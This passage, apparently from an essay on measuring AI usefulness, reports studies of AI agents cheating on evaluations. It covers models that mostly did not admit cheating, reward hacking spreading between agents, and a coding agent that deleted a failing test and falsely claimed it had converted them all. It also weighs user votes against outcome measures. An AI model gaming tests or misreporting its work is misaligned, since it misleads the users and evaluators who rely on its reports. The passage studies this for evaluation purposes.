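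The models' cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute also caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

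Counts of cheating include only the cases that someone recognises. NIST, the US government's standards institute, used software to search older test records for successful cheating and had people confirm each case it found, but warns that the software may have missed others. Kouremetis notes that NIST's rate for one cybersecurity benchmark was 0.3% of records. The much higher rate in his study may reflect newer models and a more thorough search as well as a different way of counting.

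Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) covers experiments with 20,111 agents. After learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

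Automatic checks can give wrong scores without any cheating. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) examined a customer-service benchmark on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading program, so about half of its attempts counted as failures without being graded. Grading them by the benchmark's own rules closed the gap.

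An evaluator who uses outcomes also needs to read what the agent did, or at least a sample of it. A leaderboard could publish the share of attempts it graded and the success rate after removing confirmed cheating. This brings judges back, but deciding whether an agent copied an answer is usually easier than deciding whether an essay is good.

Coding agents seem to cheat less in ordinary use than in the tests with the worst results. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then said it had converted all the tests. A user who trusted that message would probably have rated the session highly.

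### When users' choices are good evidence

A serious argument can still be made for treating users' choices as the best evidence of usefulness. Users know what they were trying to do, and they notice things a researcher may not measure, such as whether a tool saves effort or makes dull work bearable. Someone who has paid for a model for months and could easily switch has seen many of its successes and failures. Replacing that person's opinion with an outcome chosen by an expert can be paternalistic. METR measured time, for instance, but a developer might sensibly accept slower work that takes less concentration.

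Those who distrust approval can reply that people often judge an answer before they know the result. An Arena voter compares two answers within minutes, and a GPT-4o user could enjoy hearing that a bad plan was brilliant long before it failed. Some mistakes never become visible to the user. A person whose swollen calf gets better without treatment cannot tell whether the reassuring answer was sound or lucky.

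The two sides are mostly right about different tasks. If someone cooks a recipe from a chatbot, their choice of chatbot the next week reflects how the food tasted. The same applies to a small program they run every day. The results of medical, legal or financial advice may come years later or depend mainly on other things, so even loyal customers may know little about how good the advice was. Spending and usage data, such as OpenRouter's, have the same weakness and also depend on price.

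Users' judgements would be more informative if platforms also asked for them later. A week after the immediate vote, a platform could ask whether the code still worked or what the doctor had said. People who had stopped using the service would be less likely to reply, and they may include those the model served worst. The platform would therefore need to follow up a random sample of users and report how many it couldn't reach.
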